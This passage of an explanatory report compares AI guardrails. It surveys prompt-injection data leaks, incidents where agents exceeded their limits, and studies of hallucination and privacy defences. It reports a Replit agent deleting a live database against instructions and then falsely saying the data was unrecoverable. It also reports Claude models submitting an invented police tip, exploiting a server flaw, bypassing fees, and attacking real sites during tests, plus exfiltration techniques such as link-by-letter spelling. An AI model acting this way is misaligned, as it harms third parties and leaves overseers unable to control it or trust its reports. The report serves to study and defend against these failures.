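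In January 2026, researchers demonstrated a similar leak in Superhuman, an email application whose assistant could read the user's inbox. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, instructions in one message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's online form. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects such cases, traces the leak to another list of approved addresses, which let Superhuman load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form can save data contained in the web address used to open it. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

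In April 2026, Capsule Security reported flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use to build their own agents. An attacker could plant instructions in a public form and make an agent send out corporate data. A company can't always keep strangers' text away from an agent, because the agent's whole job may be to read customers' enquiries. Microsoft and Salesforce patched the flaws.

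*Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classifies this case as realized harm and describes the flaws as "exploited in practice". But it names no victim, and that phrase would also describe researchers testing their own attack. Counting such entries as criminal attacks would probably give too high a figure.

Agentforce had leaked data in a different demonstration seven months earlier. Salesforce's list of approved addresses included a domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers at Noma Security registered it and received details of a company's prospective customers. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted sites. These changes closed the route Noma had found, but Capsule later found another way to get data out.

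Stricter rules can also have gaps. Anthropic designed Claude's web tool so that the model could not make up an address containing private data and visit it, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had built a site with a link for each letter, so that the order in which Claude opened the pages spelled out what it knew about the user. Paul obtained a name, a home city and an employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

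Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to deny an assistant one of three things: private data, text from strangers or a way to send information out. He thinks the last is usually the easiest to remove. These cases support the principle but also show that it is hard to apply. Copilot, for example, had no email tool, but its answers could still carry data out of the company.

### A deleted database

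In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent could run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then incorrectly reported that the deletion could not be undone, but Lemkin recovered the data.

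Lemkin's instruction could protect the live data only if the model followed it, because no permission rule kept the agent away from that data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also worked on a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

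Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, although Masad confirmed the central event. The false report could have done as much damage as the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

### An invented police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that its models took on real websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed access tokens or fees to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

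The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

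On 18 July, the model claimed on the form that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic believes that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. The same text would have been a minor fabrication in a chat window, but here it became a false witness statement because the model could also submit the form.

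Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that it had never reached them. The recipient's safeguard, rather than one of Anthropic's, therefore stopped the tip. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and notified the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

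Some other cases involved more effort. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5, while working on a researcher's statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the required fee.

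Anthropic groups most of these actions under "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this well, since nothing had blocked the model. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented it. But the university and the state agency had already restricted access, and the models got around the restrictions.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact", and it has notified the agencies involved. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When the company tested its new blocking software, the software stopped every case in the report. This test was necessary but limited, because Anthropic already knew about those cases.

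Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report does not give the number of incidents Anthropic found, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared, so readers can't use it to estimate a rate, even for Anthropic's own tests.

### The same behaviour with different denominators

Two other disclosures from 2026 do include totals, so rates can be calculated. In the first, the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*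 (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default in such tests.

The second disclosure concerns hacking exercises built by one of Anthropic's testing partners. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

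Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports three such incidents found in a search of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, and a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts.

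| Source of the count | Cases | Transcripts or runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | 9 runs | 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 incidents | About 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 incidents | About 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 25 million, and neither measures how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary work. Every run in the institute's test combined a hacking task with internet access. In most transcripts in the wider search, the model had no way to reach an outside system. An automated first scan for signs of internet access passed only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts to Claude for review. The counts also differ because one incident can include several runs, and the institute may have counted less serious actions.

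The models in both disclosures lacked some of the safeguards that Anthropic puts around its released products, so these cases are relevant to the claim that models are unsafe without added guardrails. But the models were also doing tasks that called for hacking, and in the partner's exercises they had false information about where they were. A customer's email agent would rarely be in that position. Anthropic has since added a classifier that can block a tool call when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

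The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. A developer that never searched its transcripts might have nothing to report. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore penalize those that searched most thoroughly.

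### Chats that reached other people

People's conversations with chatbots can also become public without any mistake by the model. In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company reported that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some about intimate subjects. Users had created links to share these chats and ticked a box that let search engines find them. Many probably wanted to send a chat to a friend and did not realize that strangers could find it. OpenAI soon dropped the option and worked to remove the pages from search results.

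The following month, Forbes reported a larger case that exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could list, without warning users. Keeping shared pages out of search engines by default would have prevented both exposures, which better model training would not have done.

If a service that lets people chat with invented companions goes bankrupt, a buyer may acquire its stored conversations along with its other assets, even if the model has made no mistake and no intruder has broken in.

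Users who want to keep their companions might welcome such a transfer. It would still be a privacy problem under contextual integrity, because people confided in one company's service and another company would now hold what they wrote. A promise to leave out children's chats would protect only the children the company had correctly identified.

### How much AI contributed to the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its internal AI tools. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies involvement. The theft did far more damage than any of the other cases, but it is much less clear that a language model caused it.

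*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the attack using Binance's own incident report. In June, an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his work and his colleagues. In September, they used a recruitment platform to approach a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews with a company that did not exist, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

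On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other assets.

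Apart from the internal AI tool, this attack used conventional methods. Tampered downloads, fake recruiters and stolen passwords all work against companies that use no AI. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic traced the stolen money through about 12,000 wallets and found no evidence that AI agents had made decisions about moving it, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026).

The AI tool helped the attackers get from one compromised computer to the two developers' systems, apparently a decisive step towards the wallets. That is a reason to give the tool more of the blame, but the published accounts don't explain what it did there. If it carried out commands that the engineer had permission to give, the model may have worked as intended. In that case, a more reliable model would not have helped, and Binance would have needed to limit the tool's permissions. If the attackers instead tricked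 the model into doing something the engineer could not have done, the theft would be much stronger evidence of unsafe tool use.

The attackers already controlled a colleague's computer and had spent months studying the team, so they might have reached the developers another way. But they could hardly have used the internal AI tool without first getting into the company's systems. The available evidence therefore suggests that ordinary security failures contributed more to the theft than the AI tool did.

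By 3 November, companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and Binance had promised to cover all customers' losses. However the attackers got in, the loss might have been smaller with stronger controls on the service that authorized the transfers, such as a second person's approval or a limit on how much could leave in a few minutes.

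## Comparisons of factual accuracy with and without guardrails

On a set of difficult questions, Claude Opus 4.5 made unsupported claims about half as often when it could search the web. Another guardrail runs the same question through a model twice and withholds the answer if the two replies disagree. This removed about two thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, along with a seventh of its right ones.

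### Retrieval and web search

In retrieval, software turns the question into a search query and adds passages from the results to the model's context window. Some systems search once, while others let the model search again after each step. To find who founded the company that bought a certain supplier, for example, the model must first find the buyer and then look up its founder. If the first search returns the wrong buyer, the model can give a well-sourced answer about the wrong company.

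With web search, a model can correctly answer nearly all short questions that have well-documented answers. In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly without search. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 Thinking with web search. The figures come from different test runs, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. SimpleQA itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%, which leaves little room to improve on the higher score.

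Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because benchmarks like this had become too easy for models with search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except on programming questions, the tested model is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim.

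To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. An automated judge searches for the cited source, reads its full text where possible, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole answer as a hallucination if it finds even one.

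Two postgraduate students checked the judge's decisions on more than 120 claims about research papers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time, so the judge was fairly close to human consistency, at least in this small sample from one field.

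The table gives the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Field | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
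| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helped both models greatly with research papers and medical guidelines. It did not help GPT-5.2 Thinking with legal cases or Opus 4.5 with programming, where the small increases could be due to chance. A company that added search because of the average improvement might see no benefit in its own field.

The 60% figure for Opus 4.5 counts citation errors as well as false claims, so it is not the share of the model's writing that was false. Without search, the model had to cite sources from memory, and a true claim counted as a hallucination if its citation had the wrong year. The figure also averages per-claim rates from three fields with a per-answer rate from programming. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

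In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, partly because a model's earlier answers become part of its context. For research papers, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, depending on the model. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

### Real sources and unsupported claims

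Search was much better at preventing bad references than at ensuring that real sources supported the claims. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But GPT-5.2 Thinking's overall hallucination rate with search was still 52.6%. Subtracting the 6.4% leaves about 46% of its claims citing a real source that didn't support them. The same calculation gives about 23% for Opus 4.5.

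Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the right paper and got its details right, but the claim is wrong because the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the error.

A paper's title may appear on hundreds of web pages, while its detailed findings appear only in the full text. In these tests, the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, so they could identify a relevant paper but not read it. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT-5.2 Thinking cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this difference in sources explains much of the difference between the two models' results. If so, Opus 4.5 did better partly because it chose sources that were easier to read, which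 a researcher might not consider an advantage.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents, doesn't guarantee a faithful answer either. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models often add unsupported information or contradict the documents, even when the documents are relevant.

A wrong answer can come from a poor search, a bad choice of source or a failure to use a good passage. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes how to tell these causes apart. If the model answers correctly when a tester gives it a verified passage, the search was probably at fault. If it goes wrong when the tester moves the same passage to another part of the prompt, the problem is how the model uses long texts.

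Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. Some legal research companies had promised "hallucination-free" citations because their assistants retrieved text from professional legal databases. Those databases were far more reliable than the open web, so untrustworthy websites can't explain the errors. The study appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025, and the tools have changed since.

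HalluHard takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from this study. But HalluHard's figure of 33% for Opus 4.5 with search can't be compared directly with the older results, because HalluHard counts claims and the study counted answers.

### Asking the same question twice

A consistency check compares a model's repeated answers to the same question, since invented answers tend to vary. Suppose a model is asked where a minor poet was born, and it gives the right answer, Leeds, 60% of the time and otherwise names one of many other towns. If it answers twice, both answers will be Leeds 36% of the time and will almost never be the same wrong town. Abstaining when the answers differ would eliminate nearly all the errors, but would also reduce right answers from 60% to 36%.

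If all the wrong answers are York, both answers will be York 16% of the time, and the check will miss the error. The check works well against random guesses but poorly against mistakes that a model tends to repeat.

Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four leading models of late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered each question twice, then checked whether its two answers agreed. The system returned the first answer if they did and "I don't know" otherwise.

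The published results give accuracy and a net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Accuracy minus the net score is the share of wrong answers. GPT-5 without the check had an accuracy of 0.49 and a net score of 0.05, so 44% of its answers were wrong. The other wrong-answer figures in the table come from the same calculation and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

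| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the check is worthwhile when 30L exceeds 7, so when L is above about 0.23. This threshold is highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at about 0.53. The check is therefore worthwhile for all four models unless a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

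Answers that pass the check are still unreliable. With the check, GPT-5 answered 56 of every 100 questions and got 14 of those wrong, or one in four. These errors include mistakes the model makes repeatedly, perhaps because of strong false associations like the one between Barack Obama and Chicago.

The check also adds time and expense because it needs a second answer and a comparison. A system can produce the two answers at the same time, but it can't compare them until both are finished. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, including grading, or roughly three cents each time across four models and five versions of each question. This is cheap for a question about a contract, but it would add up for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

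### Stating the penalty in the question

The consistency check lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would make the model look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. Such scoring rewards guessing, and Kalai and colleagues blame that incentive for persistent hallucination. They repeated the experiment with an "open rubric", a scoring rule added to each question. It offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors.

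Under a rule equivalent to losing one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5 scored 18 per 100 questions without the check and 30 with it. When the rule gave no credit for abstaining, GPT-5 scored 50 without the check and 51 with it, so the apparent loss disappeared. All four models scored higher with the check at every penalty tested.

The result at zero penalty partly reflects a change in procedure. Because abstaining could not earn anything, the model sensibly stopped checking whether its two answers agreed and picked the better one instead. The gain from 50 to 51 therefore comes from a different technique than the one that reduced accuracy from 49% to 42%.

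GPT-5's net score also rose without the check, from 5 to 18, when the question said that errors would be penalized. But at stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. The instructions told the models how confident they needed to be, but they were still not nearly cautious enough.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A model that adjusts well to stated penalties might therefore still guess when a user just asks for a date of birth. A company could set a threshold in its system prompt, but it would need to know how much errors harm its customers, which may vary by question.

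A plainer instruction can also greatly reduce the number of details that models invent. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reports a September 2026 test in which 16 models had to extract details from web pages. Some of the details were missing, and the pages contained decoys, such as an old price with no current one. The models invented 70.7% of the missing details by default and 20.2% when told not to guess and to return an empty value for anything not on the page.

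The instruction's effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's invented details fell from 30 to 6 across 36 pages, while Solar Pro 4's fell from 35 to 19. A marketplace for AI services ran this small test, with only one run per model. The scores cover only pages where the detail was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction made models overlook details that were there.

### Semantic entropy

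Asking a model the same question more than twice makes it possible to measure how much its answers disagree. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues tested in a 2024 *Nature* paper, groups answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Without the grouping, "Leeds", "in Leeds" and "the city of Leeds" would count as different answers.

Suppose a model answers the question about the poet ten times. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing, giving four for Leeds, three for York, two for Hull and one for Ripon. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

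H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

If all ten answers meant Leeds, H would be zero. If a developer set a threshold of 0.7, the system would answer in this case but abstain in the first.

H would also be zero if all ten answers meant York. As Huang notes, agreement among answers from the same model isn't independent confirmation. Semantic entropy therefore misses errors that the model repeats, just as asking twice does, and generating ten answers takes more compute than generating two. Its advantage is that the developer can choose how much disagreement to tolerate.

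### Checking claim by claim

Consistency checks suit short answers, but a long report may contain one wrong date among fifty correct statements, and discarding it would waste the correct ones. Claim-by-claim verification splits a draft into separate statements, looks for evidence on each, and removes or corrects those that fail.

The evidence for checking a draft can come from the model itself or from outside. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them and revises the draft. This can catch mistakes, but the answers come from the same weights that produced the draft. Other systems search for documents about each claim and edit the draft to match. Huang warns that such an edit can be well supported and still change what the writer meant.

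A checker's usefulness depends on how many errors there are. Suppose a checker correctly classifies 88% of both supported and unsupported claims, close to the HalluHard judge's rate of agreement with people. If 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, it removes about 26 of them, along with about 8 supported claims. About 6% of the remaining claims are unsupported, down from 30%.

If only one claim in 100 is unsupported, the same checker flags about 13 claims, 12 of them wrongly. This case is realistic because GPT-5 models have hallucination rates of around 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented subjects. Deleting flagged claims without human review could therefore make an already accurate report worse.

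Human review is slow. The two students in the HalluHard study took around ten hours to extract and check their 120 or so claims, because they had to understand the research papers first. An assistant can produce that many claims in a few minutes.

### Detectors on new material

A detector tuned on one kind of text may do worse on another. The claim-checking method SAFE, for example, searches for evidence on each claim but reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. This works for facts found in encyclopedias, but the sentence that supports a research claim is often deep inside a paper, where SAFE is likely to miss it. On the HalluHard research claims, SAFE agreed with people on whether a claim was supported 81.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the judge that read full texts. On about 120 claims, the difference is only about seven decisions, so it is suggestive at best.

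Detectors that use a model's activations can also perform worse on unfamiliar data. In 2025 tests by Lavi and colleagues, a conventional classifier lost about four times as much of its performance on unfamiliar datasets as their own method did. Two detectors with the same score on familiar material could therefore perform very differently on a company's own documents.

Many benchmarks don't measure whether a hallucination detector that works in one field also works in another, or how much detection costs. *HalluScan* (2026), which tests detectors across three high-stakes fields, lists TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FELM among the earlier benchmarks that measured neither. A high published score may only mean that a detector works on questions like those its developers used to tune it.

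Conformal factuality gives each claim in a draft a confidence score and deletes claims below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on examples with known answers so that, say, 90% of the edited drafts contain no errors. This mathematical guarantee covers new questions only if they resemble the examples, so a threshold set on biographies does not guarantee accuracy on contracts. The method can also reach its target by deleting so much that the remaining text is accurate but nearly useless.

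### Trained abstention and added checks

Developers can also train a model to abstain, which requires no second answer or separate detector. This can prevent many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its right answers on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

GPT-5-mini's trained tendency to abstain therefore lost about 6 right answers per 100 questions and prevented about 56 wrong ones, or nearly ten for each right answer lost. The consistency check on GPT-5 prevented only about four for each right answer lost. But GPT-5-mini has less factual knowledge, so most of its guesses are wrong. Even abstaining at random would prevent 3.5 wrong answers for each right one lost, compared with only 0.9 for GPT-5. Relative to random abstention, the added check was more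 selective than the trained tendency to abstain. Since this compares two different models, it doesn't settle which approach is better in general.

The experiment also shows that an instruction of a sentence or two can override trained abstention, reducing GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%. That is desirable if a user wants a guess, but a user who writes "just give me your best answer" out of impatience might turn off this protection by accident. A check that runs outside the model doesn't depend on the model abstaining, although an instruction can still change the answers it compares.

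Trained abstention may also work worst on the questions where people need it most. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains a little information about an obscure item, enough to encourage a guess but not to support a correct answer. This resembles the experiments in which a familiar name suppressed a model's tendency to say "I don't know".

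Reasoning before answering did not have a consistent effect on how often models abstained. GPT-5.2 abstained more when it reasoned, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. A developer therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will be more cautious than its predecessor.

Any of these approaches can make a model refuse questions it could have answered, though how often depends on the method. A better signal can reduce these needless refusals. The small policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained on a model's internal components cut them by more than half.

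### When the retrieved source is wrong

Consistency checks look for disagreement between a model's answers, so they may miss an error if every answer uses the same bad source. Suppose a user asks who holds an office now, and the retrieved page names the previous holder. A model that copies that name is faithful to the page but wrong. It would give the same name if asked again, and a claim checker that reads only that page would approve it.

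Methods that make a model rely more on retrieved text can even make this worse. Context-aware decoding, one of the methods in Huang's review, compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the passage. A simple version of its score is

s(word) = ln p(with passage) − ln p(without passage)

Suppose a bridge opened in 1978, but the passage gives 1987. The passage raises the model's probability for 1987 from 0.1 to 0.6 and lowers its probability for 1978 from 0.5 to 0.3. The score is about 1.8 for the wrong year and −0.5 for the right one. The method favours the passage, as designed, but this makes the answer less accurate.

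Consulting several sources helps only if they are independent. Five websites may all have copied the same mistaken article, and a model that counts them as five confirmations will become more confident for no good reason. The Astute RAG system tries to avoid this by labelling the source of each passage and grouping claims that agree. In tests that Huang cites, the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 on another, with an overall gain of 0.6. Labelling sources therefore has limited use unless the model can also judge which ones to trust.

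A developer can avoid many bad pages by restricting search to a curated collection, as the legal research companies did. Somebody then has to keep the collection up to date, and when it doesn't cover a question, the assistant must either decline to answer or rely on the model's memory.

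## Comparisons of privacy with and without guardrails

Google pretrained the language model VaultGemma with a mathematical limit on how much it could learn from any single passage. In Google's test, the model reproduced none of its training text. In an independent test that used frequently repeated text, it reproduced 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for a related model trained without the limit.

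Private training protects only training data. Suppose the mailbox assistant memorized a stranger's phone number in pretraining and can also read an email about its owner's clinic appointment. Private training might have kept the number out of the weights, but it can't protect the email, which the assistant reads after training ends. Encrypting the mailbox on the provider's servers would hide the email from the provider's staff, but the number would still be in the weights. Neither measure would stop the assistant from telling a colleague about the appointment.

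### Removing names and other identifiers

Developers can search training text for names, addresses and telephone numbers and replace them with placeholders. This is fairly inexpensive and removes details that can do direct harm. But deleting names does not make text anonymous. If an email reads "[NAME], our only Norwegian engineer, has an appointment at the oncology clinic on Tuesday", everyone at the company still knows who it is, and an outsider could find out from the staff page. In the experiment by Lermen and colleagues, an AI agent identified two thirds of forum users whose names and links the researchers had removed.

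In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing identifiers reduced leakage from 5,000 fictional patient records. They added 100 records that each contained an invented drug name, such as "Mabsartinib", and fine-tuned two open models on the collection. They then measured how much probability the models gave the invented drug when shown the start of the record or asked what the patient took. Removing identifiers did little to reduce leakage, because the software replaced names and addresses but left the drug names.

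The test is somewhat harsh because it gives no credit for hiding the patient's name. A drug name alone usually harms nobody, but in this test only one patient took each invented drug, so anyone who knew that could identify the patient from the drug name.

Incomplete redaction can increase memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn rough drafts into polished emails, some of which included a secret four-digit code. When the draft contained the code, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it without the draft. When the researchers redacted the code from the draft but left it in the polished version, the models could produce it only by memorizing it. A company that redacts its customers' messages but not its own replies could cause the same problem.

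### Removing duplicates

Models memorize repeated text more readily, so developers also delete extra copies. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nikhil Kandpal's team found in 2022 that this can substantially reduce extraction of training data. Deduplication has few drawbacks, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, a 2022 paper by Katherine Lee and colleagues, argues that it improves models.

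Near-copies are harder to remove than exact copies. The same telephone number may appear in the signatures of a thousand different emails. There is also no safe number of copies. In one of the email experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes appeared up to 64 times in the training data, and the model reproduced many that appeared only four times. Codes that appeared twice showed signs of memorization in this data, but not in data where every code appeared twice.

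### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

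Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose S contains every model that would reveal Anna's telephone number when asked, and training without her email has a 0.1% chance of producing such a model, perhaps by a lucky guess. Adding the email can raise this chance to at most about 0.11% when ε is 0.1, or 0.74% when ε is 2. When ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the formula allows any probability up to 100%.

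The usual method changes how each training step works:

1. For each example in a batch, the algorithm computes a gradient, which is the adjustment to the weights that would best fit that example.
2. It clips each gradient, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed length. An unusual telephone number that would have caused a large adjustment now has a limited effect.
3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise scaled to the clipping length, and updates the weights.

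The noise hides whether any one example was in the batch. Patterns that many examples share, such as grammar, add up and remain detectable despite the noise. Larger batches therefore help, but they require more computation. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that computing a separate gradient for each example also takes much more time and memory than ordinary training. The method protects against someone who has the weights, which is more protection than a hosted service needs if its users see only the model's output.

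Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Pythia 1B, with and without differential privacy, then tried to tell which records were in the fine-tuning data. On text similar to the model's pretraining data, their strongest attack had an average AUROC of 1.00 without differential privacy, 0.78 with an ε of 8 and 0.64 with an ε of 0.1, where 0.5 is chance.

The 0.64 is higher than the guarantee should allow. If the researchers assigned records at random, no attack should average more than about 0.53 at that ε. Something other than leakage from the protected model probably contributed to the 0.64, perhaps the attack's comparison model, which the researchers trained on other records from the same dataset. The true leakage at an ε of 8 may therefore also be lower than it appears.

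### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens (about two and a half pages), not people or facts. If a document appears twice in the training data, each copy counts as a separate record.

The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier and later Gemma model they compared had memorized some text.

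Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, suspected that most of the sampled passages had appeared only once, and models rarely memorize such text. So they used about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma, the differentially private model, completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

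These results are compatible with the guarantee, which weakens with each copy of a passage. If a passage appears in five sequences, the factor in the formula rises from e² (about 7) to e¹⁰ (about 22,000). In the independent test, the researchers could not confirm that the training text included these passages, because Google has not published it. In a separate test, 2 of 200 simple prompts produced details of real people, but Diwan and colleagues do not treat this as proof of memorization.

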